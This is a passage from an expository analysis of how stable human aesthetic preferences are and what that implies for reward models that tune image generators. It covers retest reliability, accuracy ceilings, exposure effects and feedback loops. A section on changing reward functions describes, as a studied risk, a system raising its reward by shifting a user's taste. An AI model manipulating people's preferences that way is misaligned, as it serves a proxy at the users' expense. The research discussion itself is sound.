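Every group did better than chance, and even the undergraduates moved images by about one place on average. The groups were small, and the elderly participants lived in Vienna while the others lived in the United States, so the decline in old age is less certain than the low figure for young children.

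Pugach and colleagues conclude that human taste is rather unstable. They report an average rank correlation of 0.27 between the two sessions, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 identical ones, and suggest that reliability declines within days. That correlation is hard to reconcile with their own index, which averaged 2.56 over all participants. That average means images moved by 1.44 places, and a shift of that size normally goes with a rank correlation of roughly 0.65. They based their main analysis on the index, which seems the safer measure.

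A value near 0.65 would also fit most of the earlier retests they collect. In 2006, Hönekopp found a correlation of 0.74 when students rated the attractiveness of faces twice, a week apart. In 2010, McManus and colleagues found average correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 for nine adults who judged geometric shapes twice, about five months apart. If a rating is the sum of a settled part and a random part, the retest correlation equals the settled part's share of the variation between images. Under that assumption, roughly three quarters of the variation in the students' ratings was settled.

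The correlation after five months is not much lower than the one after a week, which points to random variation more than to drifting taste. The comparison is only suggestive, because faces and geometric shapes are so different. But Pugach and colleagues cite another result that supports the same conclusion. Experimenters had shifted people's preferences among faces and landscapes, and the shifts were gone a week later.

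Memory seems to play some part in how consistently people rank images, since participants who recognised more of the images at the second session also tended to have more stable rankings. But earlier studies by Graham, Halpern and others found that people with Alzheimer's disease, who remember such images much worse, rank them about as consistently as healthy people of the same age, apparently without recalling their first ranking.

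People's preferences for particular pictures are more stable than their preferences for the subjects of those pictures. Pugach and colleagues compared each person's ranking of the painted portraits with her ranking of photographs of the same sitters, made in the same session. The index was only about 1.6, not far above chance, so a person's favourite face in the photographs was a poor guide to her favourite in the paintings.

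### A second look that corrects the first

Retests on generated images are rarer. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) includes a small one. One representative from each of three organisations for people with disabilities rated generated images from 1 to 5 on how well they portrayed the community. One of the representatives rated some of the images again six months later. The weighted kappa between her two sets of ratings was 0.54. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when the ratings are identical, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Most of her changes were by a single point.

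The researchers looked at some of the images she had rated differently in the two rounds and concluded that her judgment had become more refined. She lowered several ratings after noticing something she had apparently missed, such as a wrongly drawn guide dog harness or a cane where nobody would use one. She raised her rating in one case. She also had fewer images to judge in the second round, so she may have given each one more attention.

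If this explanation is right, the second rating is closer to her informed preference than the first, and averaging the two would mix a correction with the mistake it corrects. But a handful of examples is weak evidence. A rater who had become generally stricter should have given lower ratings overall, but the spread of her ratings was broadly similar in the two rounds. A rater who wavers at random will also sometimes notice a flaw in the second round that she missed in the first, and miss others that she had caught. A third round could help distinguish random wavering from improved judgment. If her judgment had improved for good, the third set of ratings should match the second set better than it matches the first.

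### A model against the person's own second ratings

*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports a more striking retest result. Thirty people in their twenties, 25 of them men, rated 300 photographs for beauty from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Each then answered 35 questions from a language model about their tastes in pictures and other things. For each person, Abe and colleagues trained a neural network on the ratings of 255 photographs. They also built a larger system, guided by the interview, that added features suggested by language models, such as what a scene evokes. They kept the other 45 photographs for testing.

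On these 45 photographs, the network's predictions differed from the participants' ratings by an average of 0.561 points, and the larger system's by 0.549. The participants rated them again more than two weeks later. Both models' predictions were closer to the first ratings than the second ratings were, even after Abe and colleagues rounded the predictions to half points to make the comparison fair. They suggest that an AI system captures a person's taste at a given moment better than the same person does later.

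This does not follow, because the second rating has a handicap that the model lacks. Suppose that a person has a settled rating s for a photograph and that each time she rates it, a new random error is added:

first rating = s + e₁

second rating = s + e₂

model's prediction = s + b

Here b is the model's error in predicting her settled rating. The model's prediction differs from her first rating by b − e₁, and her second rating differs from it by e₂ − e₁. Suppose all the errors are independent and average zero, with variance σ² for her random errors and τ² for the model's errors. The variance of the difference is then τ² + σ² for the model and 2σ² for her second rating. The model therefore predicts her first rating better than her second rating does whenever τ is smaller than σ, that is, whenever its errors about her taste are typically smaller than her momentary fluctuations.

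If a person's ratings vary randomly around her settled rating with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a model predicts that settled rating with a standard deviation of error of 0.4, the model can predict her first rating better than her own second rating does. With normally distributed errors, her second rating differs from her first by 0.56 points on average, and the model's prediction differs from it by 0.51. The prediction is closer, even though it is off from her settled rating by about 0.32 points on average, because her second rating contains new random error and the prediction does not.

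The network and the participant were also doing different tasks. The network was trained to minimize its average error, which favors predictions near the middle when the rating is uncertain. The participant was asked how beautiful she found the photograph, not to reproduce her rating from two weeks earlier. Before she rated it again, she had also studied the ratings of five other participants and predicted what each of them gave the same 45 photographs, which may have shifted her own view.

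A fairer test would have each person rate each photograph several times, then compare how well the model and the average of her earlier ratings predict her next one. Using the average of four earlier ratings instead of a single one reduces the variance of the prediction error from 2σ² to 1.25σ². To predict better than that average, the model would have to estimate her settled rating to within σ/2, half of her usual fluctuation.

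The experiment indicates roughly how much the ratings fluctuate. On the same assumptions, a model that predicted every settled rating exactly would still have an error equal to the retest error divided by √2. If the retest error were 0.6 points, for example, this minimum error would be 0.42. Some of the best system's error of 0.549 points is therefore noise that no knowledge of the person could remove.

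### The ceiling that inconsistency puts on accuracy

The same reasoning limits how accurately any reward model can predict pairwise comparisons. Suppose that a rater has a settled preference in every pair, that each of her picks matches it with probability p, and that her picks at two different times are independent. She repeats herself if both picks match her preference or both miss it, so her repeat rate is

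a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If she repeats 80% of her picks, then 2a − 1 is 0.6, its square root is about 0.775, and p is about 0.89. A reward model that correctly predicted her settled preference in every pair would match about 89% of her picks. No score based only on the prompt and the images could do better, because the other 11% depart from that preference at random.

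The ceiling on a model's accuracy is higher than the repeat rate, and researchers sometimes confuse the two. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), which concerns written reports, found that experts agreed with one another on 71.4% of comparisons. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, and so describes its own model's 65.7% as close to the limit. If the experts shared one settled preference and departed from it at random, the formula would put the ceiling at about 83%, which leaves the model much more room to improve. But experts also disagree because their tastes differ, so agreement between them is a poor substitute for retesting the same person.

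By the formula, PickScore's 70.5% accuracy would be the best possible only if users repeated about 58% of their picks. This calculation is rough because ties get half credit. Pick-a-Pic includes no planned retest to measure how often its users repeat their picks.

The 89% figure also depends on assumptions that are often false, such as that every pair is equally difficult. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest that contradicts this, though it used chatbot answers instead of images. Ten people compared the same 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of all pairs, 73.9% of pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of pairs where they had called it slightly better. These rates may be a little lower than forced choices would have given, because a second verdict of "about the same"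 did not count as agreement.

At the same repeat rate, the ceiling is lower if the rater is more certain about some pairs than others. At the extreme, she might always pick the same image in 60% of pairs and choose at random in the other 40%. She would then repeat 60% + 20% = 80% of her picks, and the best model would also get 80% right, since it could only guess on the random ones. So for a repeat rate of 80%, the ceiling is between 80% and 89%, depending on how her uncertainty is spread over the pairs.

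The spread also depends on which pairs developers keep. A test set filtered for clear majorities, as Ma and colleagues filtered HPSv3's training pairs, would contain fewer close calls than a set of pairs that users generated themselves, so its ceiling would be higher. Accuracy on one kind of test set therefore cannot be compared with a ceiling estimated on the other.

Memory can break the assumption of independence. A rater who remembers her first pick, or wants to look consistent, will repeat it even if she chose it at random, and the formula will then set the ceiling too high. This matters if developers reward consistency. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a scheme in which an employer has annotators label some examples twice and pays them according to how often their two labels match. This avoids the cost of hiring experts to check the labels, but it also gives annotators a reason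 to remember their first answers.

The formula also requires both picks to be equally reliable. Suppose a rater looks more carefully the second time, as the disability organisation's representative may have done, and her second picks match her settled preference 95% of the time. A repeat rate of 80% then implies that her first picks matched it only about 83% of the time, and a model tested on those first picks would face that lower ceiling. If her taste itself changed between the two sessions, the repeat rate gives no ceiling for either session, because she might have been perfectly consistent on each day.

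If she constructed her preference when asked, there was no settled preference for her picks to match. The calculation still works if we replace the settled preference with the answer she gives most often when asked in that particular way. The result is then a limit on how predictable her answers are.

### Comparing two images and rating one

Choosing between two images and rating each one can produce different amounts of disagreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, do both for the same 150 paintings. The specialists judged brush technique, coloration, composition, mood and overall quality. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After two days of rest, they compared pairs from the same category and could declare a tie.

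Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how well the experts' rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.795 when the experts compared paintings in pairs and 0.697 when they rated them. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as mood. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% when Zhao and colleagues converted their ratings into picks for the same pairs.

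Part of the reason is that people use rating scales differently. One expert's ratings averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. With only five possible ratings for 50 paintings, an expert also has to give many paintings the same rating even if she can tell them apart. Comparisons avoid both problems, but they took about 108 hours of the experts' time, against 7 for the ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained when the number of judgments was equalised. The researchers could not rule out an effect of familiarity, since the experts rated every painting before comparing them.

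These figures measure agreement between experts, so they do not show which format would make a single expert more consistent. Comparisons were tested for this directly. Each expert judged 30 pairs twice, with at least ten other pairs in between, and gave the same verdict in 78.3% to 93.3% of cases, depending on the expert. That is high for a choice with three options. But at the experts' usual pace, ten pairs take only about four minutes, so some experts may have remembered their first verdicts. The rates are therefore better evidence of consistency within a sitting than of preferences that last for weeks.

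The experts also rarely contradicted themselves. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and between 0.10% and 4.47% of the experts' triples broke this rule. Random picks without ties would break it in a quarter of triples. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent such cycles, so their rarity supports using it, at least when specialists judge one named quality at a time and must look at each pair for ten seconds or more. Users who click on whichever picture they like may be less consistent.

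Comparing images is not always easier than rating them. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* dropped comparison after early trials because the organisations' representatives found many pairs too hard. One image might treat a disabled person like a child while another left out the disability altogether, and the representatives could not consistently say which was worse. They also struggled to judge how an image portrayed the community separately from how well it was made, so each image received one overall rating.

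The two cases differ in what the rater has to weigh. Zhao and colleagues' experts mostly judged one quality at a time, and it is easier to see which of two paintings has the better composition than to decide whether one deserves a 3 or a 4. The representatives had to trade off different kinds of failure, and seeing two images side by side made this trade-off harder to avoid. Most preference datasets for generators are closer to the representatives' task, because they ask for an overall choice between images that differ in several ways at once. The higher agreement that Zhao and colleagues found for comparisons may therefore not hold for these datasets.

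### Sides, order and what else is on the screen

A rater can also be consistent because of where the images appear rather than which one she prefers. Suppose she has a firm preference in 80% of pairs and always picks the left image in the rest. If the retest keeps the same layout, she repeats every pick, and the formula gives a ceiling of 100%. If the app places the images at random each time, she picks the same image again in only half of the doubtful pairs, and her repeat rate falls to 90%. A score could also match at most 90% of her picks, since it does not depend on where an image appeared.

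Researchers usually guard against such effects without reporting their size. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), which tests a method for rewriting prompts, randomized the left and right positions in every comparison. *Affine Geometry, Visual Sensation, and Preference for Symmetry* (2018) used a more careful design. Thirty people saw 20 pairs of images twice each, with positions balanced between left and right. Half of them rated single images before choosing between pairs, and the other half chose between pairs first. Balancing the task order would have removed the main doubt about Zhao and colleagues' comparison, where the ratings always came first.

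If a rater tends to pick the left image, random placement keeps that habit from favouring one generator, because each generator's images appear on the left about half the time. But some individual labels still record where an image was, and the reward model trains on them as if they recorded what the rater liked.

The experts in Zhao and colleagues' study may have had such a habit of favouring one side of the screen. They chose the painting labelled A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons, depending on the expert. If they had no lean toward A and the better painting was equally likely to carry either label, the figure should be 50%, or a little less because some verdicts were ties. But the better painting may have happened to be A more often. Showing the same pairs again with the labels swapped would distinguish between these explanations.

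A user's choice can also depend on the other images in the session. Pick-a-Pic's app keeps each winner on screen, so from the second click on, the user compares an image she has already chosen with one she has never seen. If she tends to stand by her earlier choice, the older image gains an advantage unrelated to how it looks, and if she gets bored of it, the newer one does. Random placement would not remove either effect, because both depend on which image she has already seen, wherever it appears. To measure them, researchers would have to show some of the same pairs to the same users later, with neither image carried over from the previous choice.

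## How exposure and fashion change what people like

Besides varying at random, a person's picks can shift in a lasting way, often in the same direction as other people's. One cause is the mere exposure effect, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968. People come to like a thing more after encountering it repeatedly, even if they learn nothing new about it and do not remember seeing it. Psychologists have found the effect with polygons, nonsense words and photographs of people.

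### Impressionist paintings in library books

Cutting (2003) asked whether mere exposure helps to keep famous paintings popular. He paired each of 66 Impressionist works from the painter Gustave Caillebotte's collection with another work by the same artist, similar in date, style and subject. To estimate how often people might have seen each image, he and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions and found 4,232 in 980 books. Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times, while some works appeared only twice.

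When 166 students saw pairs of images and picked the one they liked better, they chose the one reproduced more often in books 59% of the time. They said they recognised fewer than 3% of the images, and those who had studied art history or visited museums showed the same tendency as those who had not. The tendency was stronger when one image appeared much more often than the other.

Publishers may reproduce the better paintings, and students may like those paintings because they are better. One of Cutting's two arguments against this explanation is that children aged six to nine, who had seen much less art, picked the more reproduced image only 51% of the time. This is weak evidence, because children may also be worse judges of painting.

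Cutting's classroom experiment is stronger evidence. Over 21 lectures, he showed a new class 51 of the pairs, one image at a time, for about two seconds each and without comment. The students saw each less reproduced image four times and each more reproduced image once. At the next lecture, 116 students compared the pairs and picked the more reproduced image 48% of the time. The earlier class, which had not been shown the images in lectures, had picked it 57% of the time for the same pairs. Both classes judged the same paintings, so differences in quality cannot explain the gap. But Cutting compared two groups of students and did not test the same people before and after the showings.

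If we treat all the pairs alike, a change from 57% to 48% moves the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores by about 0.36. If people were otherwise equally likely to choose either of two images, a shift of that size would lead them to choose the more familiar one 59% of the time. A few extra glimpses over several weeks were apparently enough to cause this shift.

### Whether exposure reveals quality

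All of Cutting's paintings were by admired artists. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tested how repeated viewing affects people's liking for bad paintings. They compared landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose work critics have called kitsch, with little-known landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings during seven weeks of classes, some paintings more often than others. The students and a control group who had not seen the paintings in class then rated how much they liked each of the 60 paintings on a 10-point scale.

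The control group gave Kinkade's paintings an average of 5.8, and the students who had seen them in class gave them 4.92. Millais's paintings averaged 5.22 in the control group and 5.67 among the students who had seen them, a difference small enough to be chance. Meskin and colleagues conclude that repeated viewing lets people see how good or bad a painting is. Meskin compares Kinkade's work to a badly made beer, whose faults become obvious only after a few drinks.

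If they are right, a preference that lasts through many viewings is more trustworthy than a first impression, and a reward model trained on quick clicks has learned from the worse evidence. But the experiment gives this conclusion limited support. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophical paper that criticises the experiment, points out that the difference between the effects of exposure on good and bad art was not statistically significant. The students who had seen the paintings in class also gave lower ratings to those they had seen five times than to those they had seen once. This was true for both artists, though for Millais it could have been chance. The University of Leeds nonetheless announced, in *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, that people liked Millais more after exposure.

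The control group also liked Kinkade's paintings significantly more than Millais's. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* treats this as a problem for the experiment, because the researchers had decided in advance which paintings were bad. Meskin and colleagues could reply that their theory predicts that viewers will miss some faults at first.

Boredom is another possible explanation. Of the 60 paintings, 48 were by Kinkade, so the students saw far more of his style than of Millais's. They may have grown tired of Kinkade's style without noticing anything wrong with it.

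Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, suggest repeated viewing as a rough test of whether art is bad. They had considered using the painter Armen Eloyan's work as bad art in follow-up experiments, but dropped him when they came to like his paintings more. Choosing paintings this way makes a follow-up less informative because it excludes some cases in which exposure made a supposedly bad painting more likeable.

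Cutting's results do not rule out that exposure reveals quality. His paintings may all have had merits that students noticed only on a second or third look, although two-second glimpses give little time for that. To tell whether exposure reveals quality or simply increases liking, researchers would need equal numbers of good and bad paintings, several artists of each kind, and independent judges to decide which paintings are good.

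Whether exposure makes people like whatever is familiar matters for Hume's standard of taste, because his true judges get their practice by looking at many works. If it does, the practice that improves a judge's discernment may also bias her towards the kind of work she practised on.

### What other people seem to like

Fashion can change people's choices without repeated exposure, because people often follow one another. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* describes a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, in which more than 14,000 people could listen to songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants could not see what others had done. The rest belonged to one of eight separate groups and saw how often others in their group had downloaded each song.

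In all eight groups, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular than when people chose independently. Different songs reached the top in different groups. The songs that did best with independent listeners rarely did very badly, and those that did worst rarely did very well, but the success of the other songs varied widely between groups. Download counts also affected which songs people tried, so the experiment shows more about what people choose than about what they would have enjoyed.

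Something similar could happen in an online gallery that displays how many people like each image. A reward model trained on clicks from such a gallery would learn partly from which images happened to become popular early. Blind comparisons, in which a voter sees two images without other people's verdicts, avoid that direct influence, but they cannot remove the effect of what was already popular before the voter took part.

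### Whether people tire of the "AI look"

These experiments are hard to apply to generated images because people rarely see the same generated image many times. They see new images that may share a look. Nanay argues in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism* that the mere exposure findings, as they stand, do not rule out facts about aesthetic value. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* explains his argument that repeated exposure to one painting may make people like that painting without making them like its whole style. The paper replies that an effect on single paintings still matters for famous works, which owe much of their status to repetition. This reply does not help with generated images, where the question is whether exposure to some images changes how people judge new ones.

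Research on paintings suggests that people might come to like a familiar AI look, as Cutting's students came to like familiar paintings, or get tired of it, as the students who saw many Kinkade paintings may have done.

Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, suggests that artists may start to avoid images that are too smooth and perfect, so that nobody suspects them of using AI. He describes a local contest whose organiser thought a real photograph by Suzi Dougherty looked "too perfect", mistook it for a generated image and disqualified it. This shows that some people have learned to associate polish with AI, but not that they like polish less, since the organiser objected to where he thought the photograph came from.

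There is also some evidence of discontent among developers. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the aesthetics of image generators, cites the Flux Krea team, which found systematic biases in popular aesthetic reward models in 2025. This finding is about what the scores favour and does not show that viewers' taste has changed.

Neither Arielli's argument nor these findings come from following the same viewers over time. To measure a change in taste, researchers could ask the same people to compare the same images every few months, add new images in the same styles, and record what else they had been looking at. The Arena votes that Ban and colleagues used cover more than a year, so they might show whether one generator's images began to win less often against another's. But the site's voters may also have changed, which can look like a change in taste.

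### How a generator's images could change the next score

If the images that a generator makes affect people's taste, tuning it on their choices creates a feedback loop:

1. Raters choose between images, and developers train a reward model on their choices.
2. Developers tune a generator to get higher scores, which moves its images towards whatever the reward model favours.
3. People see these images in the app and wherever users post them.
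4. Seeing them changes what people like.
5. People choose again, now between images from tuned generators, and developers use the new choices to train the next reward model.

Ban and colleagues' work with Arena's votes already covers most of these steps. For generated images, the evidence above leaves the fourth step uncertain.

The range of images could narrow even if nobody's taste changed. A user who would love a rough woodcut cannot choose one if she sees only two glossy pictures, and the next reward model learns only which of the two she prefers. Developers who filter their data with aesthetic scores can narrow the choices further.

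We can use a simple model to see how far taste might move if the fourth step does happen. Suppose images vary in polish from 0 to 100, and t is the level that people like best. The score slightly overvalues polish, so the tuned generator makes images at t + b. Seeing them moves taste a fraction e of the way towards them. Everything else people look at moves taste a fraction h of the way back to its original level, a. After each round,

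new t = t + e × b + h × (a − t)

Taste stops moving when t = a + (e × b)/h. If b is 5, e is 0.1 and h is 0.05, taste settles 10 points above its original level and the generator settles 15 points above it. A developer who compared each round's images with what people liked then would find an error of only 5 points every time. If people tired of polish at the same rate, e would be −0.1 and taste would settle 10 points below its original level. If the score had no error, b would be 0 and the loop would not move taste.

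These numbers are only an illustration, and people would not all change in the same way. The example still shows why a small error can matter more than its size suggests, and why frequent retraining on fresh votes might not reveal the change.

### Which of a person's preferences should count

If seeing polished images changes what a user likes, a developer who wants to satisfy the user's preferences has to choose between those from before the change and those from after it. Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

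Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function, which assigns a number to each action a system might take. Carroll and colleagues let a person's reward function change over time and let the system's actions influence that change. The same sequence of actions can then have different total rewards, depending on which of the person's reward functions we use to evaluate it.

For example, imagine a user who enjoys plain images at 7 and polished ones at 5. If she sees polished images for a year, her enjoyment of plain images falls to 4 and her enjoyment of polished ones rises to 10. If she sees plain images, her taste stays the same. Over two years, the totals are:

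| How we evaluate the images | Plain images both years | Polished images both years |
|---|---|---|
| By her original taste | 7 + 7 = 14 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| By the taste she has each year | 7 + 7 = 14 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| By the taste she would have after a year of polished images | 4 + 4 = 8 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Plain images score higher by her original taste, but polished ones score higher in the other two rows, even though she would enjoy them less at first. A system that maximised the total in the second row could therefore raise that total by changing her taste into one that is easier to satisfy.

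Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define an AI system's goal when people's preferences can change. They found that each one either risked encouraging unwanted influence or made the system too cautious. Measuring a person's preferences more accurately cannot solve the problem alone, because measurements taken at different times may all be correct and still differ.

Comparing her enjoyment across years is also difficult. If we subtracted 2 from every score for her changed taste in the second year, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to that year's choices would make the same predictions. But polished images would then total 13 in the second row, and plain images would have the higher total. We cannot tell from her choices within each year which set of numbers is right.

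By the standard of informed preference, her later taste would count for more if exposure had taught her to notice faults in plain images, but not if it had only made her used to polished ones.

The tuning methods described earlier are not meant to change taste, so any change would be a side effect. They score images individually, and an image gets no credit for making people like the next one more. A developer who instead tuned a system for how much people used it over several months could reward it for influencing them.

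### Reversed alignment and value capture

Developers try to align an image generator with a collective preference. Guo and colleagues argue that using the generator also aligns people with it and with the preference it encodes, an effect they call reversed alignment.

When users' requests change, they may be adapting to what the generator does well, or their taste may have changed. Someone who stops asking for harsh, underexposed photographs may still prefer them but have given up on getting them. Arielli compares a user to a witness who describes a suspect to a police artist. The drawing reflects her description but can also alter her memory of the face. Similarly, a user who begins with a vague idea may form a clearer one from the generator's first attempts.

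Guo and colleagues tested whether generators and reward models follow requests for deliberately unattractive images. Their results provide evidence about the pressure on users, but they did not measure whether users' taste changes. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups generators with different looks for several months, then asking both groups to choose between images that neither generator made. If each group's choices moved towards the look of the generator it had used, that would be evidence that its taste had changed.

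Guo and colleagues also apply the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which someone with rich and subtle values meets a simplified or numerical version of them and lets it guide her decisions. For example, a person might start walking for her health and end up caring mainly about her step count. They argue that a single score for beauty similarly replaces the aim of making beautiful images with the aim of getting high scores.

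The comparison fits developers better than generators or most users. Training a generator to raise a score is ordinary proxy optimisation, because the generator has no richer idea of beauty to lose. Most users never see the score, so they cannot adopt it as a goal. Developers do see it, and a team that judges its work by benchmark scores might come to care more about the benchmark than about the images. Showing that this had happened would require evidence about how developers make decisions, such as whether they release a higher-scoring generator when they think its images are worse.

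Value capture and reversed alignment could each occur without the other. A developer can fixate on a score while users' taste stays the same, and users can get used to polished images without knowing that a score exists.

### Artists who change taste

One reply to these worries is that art has always changed the taste of its audience. William Wordsworth wrote in 1815 that a great and original author has to create the taste by which people will enjoy him. When Caillebotte left his collection of Impressionist paintings to the French state in 1894, many people thought they didn't belong in a museum, and the painter Jean-Léon Gérôme reportedly called them filth. After years of argument, the state accepted 38 of them, and some are now among the best-loved paintings in the world.

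Cutting thinks that museums and publishers help hold a culture together when they repeat the images people already like, and he sees nothing sinister in it. On this view, the influence of generators on taste is not in itself an objection to them. A critic would have to show that they influence taste for the worse, or in a way that users would reject if they understood it.

But Wordsworth's original author offers something that the audience does not yet like, whereas tuning on preference scores moves a generator towards images like those that raters have already chosen. If a reward model trained on the choices of Gérôme's admirers had guided French painters, it would have discouraged Impressionism. Users can still ask a generator for something unfamiliar, and artists can use its images in ways that nobody expected. The artists' work can change the next reward model if developers collect new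 judgments from people who have seen it, but PickScore still reflects the taste of users who made their choices in 2023.

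## How much taste people share, and how well models learn the rest

PickScore gives an image the same score for every viewer, so at best it captures shared taste, the part of their judgments that people have in common. Private taste is the part that is particular to one person and that she would repeat if asked again. A single score loses little if private taste is small. Otherwise, a developer who wants to please a particular user needs a score fitted to her, and researchers have begun to build reward models that provide one.

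### Separating private taste from noise

Suppose many people rate the same images. We can write each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + image's shared appeal + rater's private liking for the image + noise

Leniency is how high a person rates images in general. It does not affect which image she prefers, so researchers usually subtract it. If the remaining parts are independent, their variances add up. Call them S for shared appeal, P for private liking and N for noise. Two correlations are then enough to separate them:

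correlation between two people's ratings = S / (S + P + N)

correlation between one person's first and second ratings = (S + P) / (S + P + N)

If the first correlation is 0.3 and the second is 0.7, shared taste makes up 30% of the variation, private taste 40% and noise the other 30%.

When everyone rates each image only once, researchers can calculate only the first correlation. From it they can tell that 70% of the variation is not shared, but not how much of that 70% is private taste. Someone who gave a picture of a lighthouse an unusually high rating may have a lasting fondness for it or may have been in a good mood. To find out which, researchers have to ask the same person to rate the picture again.

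Researchers can distinguish some of a person's taste from noise without asking her to rate any painting twice. If she dislikes abstract paintings, she will rate them low in both halves of a collection, whereas noise in one half does not carry over to the other. But if she likes one painting in a way unconnected with her other ratings, that liking cannot be distinguished from noise until she rates the painting again.

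Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed a dataset in which 55 people rated the pleasantness of hundreds of odours. After he subtracted each person's average and each odour's average, 68% of the variance remained, a mix of private taste and noise. When people smelled the same substance again, these remainders correlated at only 0.31, so private taste made up roughly 21% of the variance and noise about 47%.

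Repeat ratings cannot separate a rater's personal taste from the same rater's consistent mistakes. A rater who never notices extra fingers will like the same flawed images both times, and the calculation will count that oversight as taste.

### Faces, landscapes and art

In 2006, Hönekopp concluded that private taste matters about as much as shared taste when people judge facial attractiveness. If the two contributed equally to his retest correlation of 0.74, each accounted for roughly 37% of the variation in the judgments.

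Averages can hide this much private taste. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.37, the average ratings of two separate groups of 50 people will correlate at about 0.97, because private tastes and noise largely cancel out within each group.

In 2018, Edward Vessel and colleagues found that people's tastes agreed more for faces and natural landscapes than for buildings and artworks. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and the outsides of buildings, and again agreed more about the landscapes. Each person's repeated judgments were about equally consistent for both, so noise alone does not explain the difference. Vessel and colleagues suggested that people share more taste for natural things than for things that a culture makes.

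For the *XPASS-Vis* dataset, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) had 129 people, mostly from Japan and China, each rate more than 600 artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos. Every rater saw 12 items of each kind twice. For art, agreement between raters was 0.24 and the retest correlation was 0.57. By the formulas above, that is roughly 24% shared taste, 33% private taste and 43% noise.

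This split is approximate. The agreement figure counts differences in raters' leniency as disagreement, which understates shared taste, and the researchers had already removed the least consistent raters, which understates noise. The figures for landscapes, 0.23 and 0.59, were almost the same as for art, which does not fit Vessel's pattern. However, these landscapes were one-minute clips from videos of people's walks, so they may have had little in common with photographs of natural scenery.

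### How people's tastes differ

Two people can disagree in different ways. Both may like smooth skin in a face, but one cares about it more. Or one may prefer abstract paintings where the other prefers figurative ones. A person may also like a particular picture for reasons that have nothing to do with her general taste. Higashi built four models to find out which kinds of disagreement matter. Each model allows everything that the previous one does and adds something:

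1. Everyone gives the same weight to each quality of an image.
2. People weight the qualities differently, but nobody counts a quality against an image if the others count it in its favour.
3. A person's weights can also be the reverse of other people's.
4. A person can also have likings for specific images that the qualities do not explain.

The system describes each image with eight numbers, which represent unnamed qualities, and predicts a person's rating as a weighted sum of them. Higashi tested this approach on ten public datasets covering about 20,000 raters, although more than half of them had rated jokes rather than images. In each dataset, he trained the models on 90% of the raters. For each remaining rater, he used some of their ratings to estimate their weights and then predicted the rest.

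The table gives a selection of his results. A gain is an increase in the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

| What people judged | Raters | Ratings used per person | Gain from personal weights | Further gain if weights can reverse | Raters opposed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, London dataset | 2,501 | 20 | +0.033 | +0.001 | 1.6% |
| Faces, SCUT-FBP5500 | 60 | 500 | +0.001 | +0.006 | 0% |
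| Photographs, EVA | 175 | 100 | +0.017 | +0.020 | 0% |
| Artworks, LAPIS | 553 | 100 | +0.123 | +0.021 | 9.6% |
| 2,345 of the same artworks, other raters | 129 | 100 | +0.028 | +0.007 | 3.1% |
| Jokes | 10,849 | 20 | +0.039 | +0.004 | 10%, mostly noise |

For faces, giving each person their own weights was enough, and letting those weights reverse added almost nothing. For artworks, personal weights helped far more, and letting them reverse helped further. For photographs, reversal helped in the EVA dataset but added only 0.003 in another, and Higashi could not tell why.

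The jokes are a useful comparison because people agreed about them least. The average rating of a joke had a correlation of only 0.34 with a person's own rating. Reversed weights hardly improved the prediction, so people can disagree a great deal without wanting opposite things.

Higashi tried the fourth model only on faces, where it did not help. In the London dataset, its predictions for faces outside the training data correlated at 0.203 with people's ratings, compared with 0.441 for the second model. This does not rule out one-off likings, because the model derives a person's image-specific likings from the same four numbers that summarise the rest of her taste. A liking unconnected to that taste would still look like noise.

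### Why 28% and 9.6% are both right

Higashi reports that 28% of the artwork raters fell on the opposite side from the population and, by a different measure, that 9.6% had weights opposed to the population's.

The 28% comes from the single direction along which raters' weights varied most. This direction runs almost exactly from figurative to abstract art and accounts for 64% of the variation in weights between people. The population leaned towards figurative art, and 28% of raters leaned towards abstract art. For the 9.6%, Higashi compared all of a rater's weights with the population's at once and counted the rater as opposed only if the two sets pointed in opposite directions overall.

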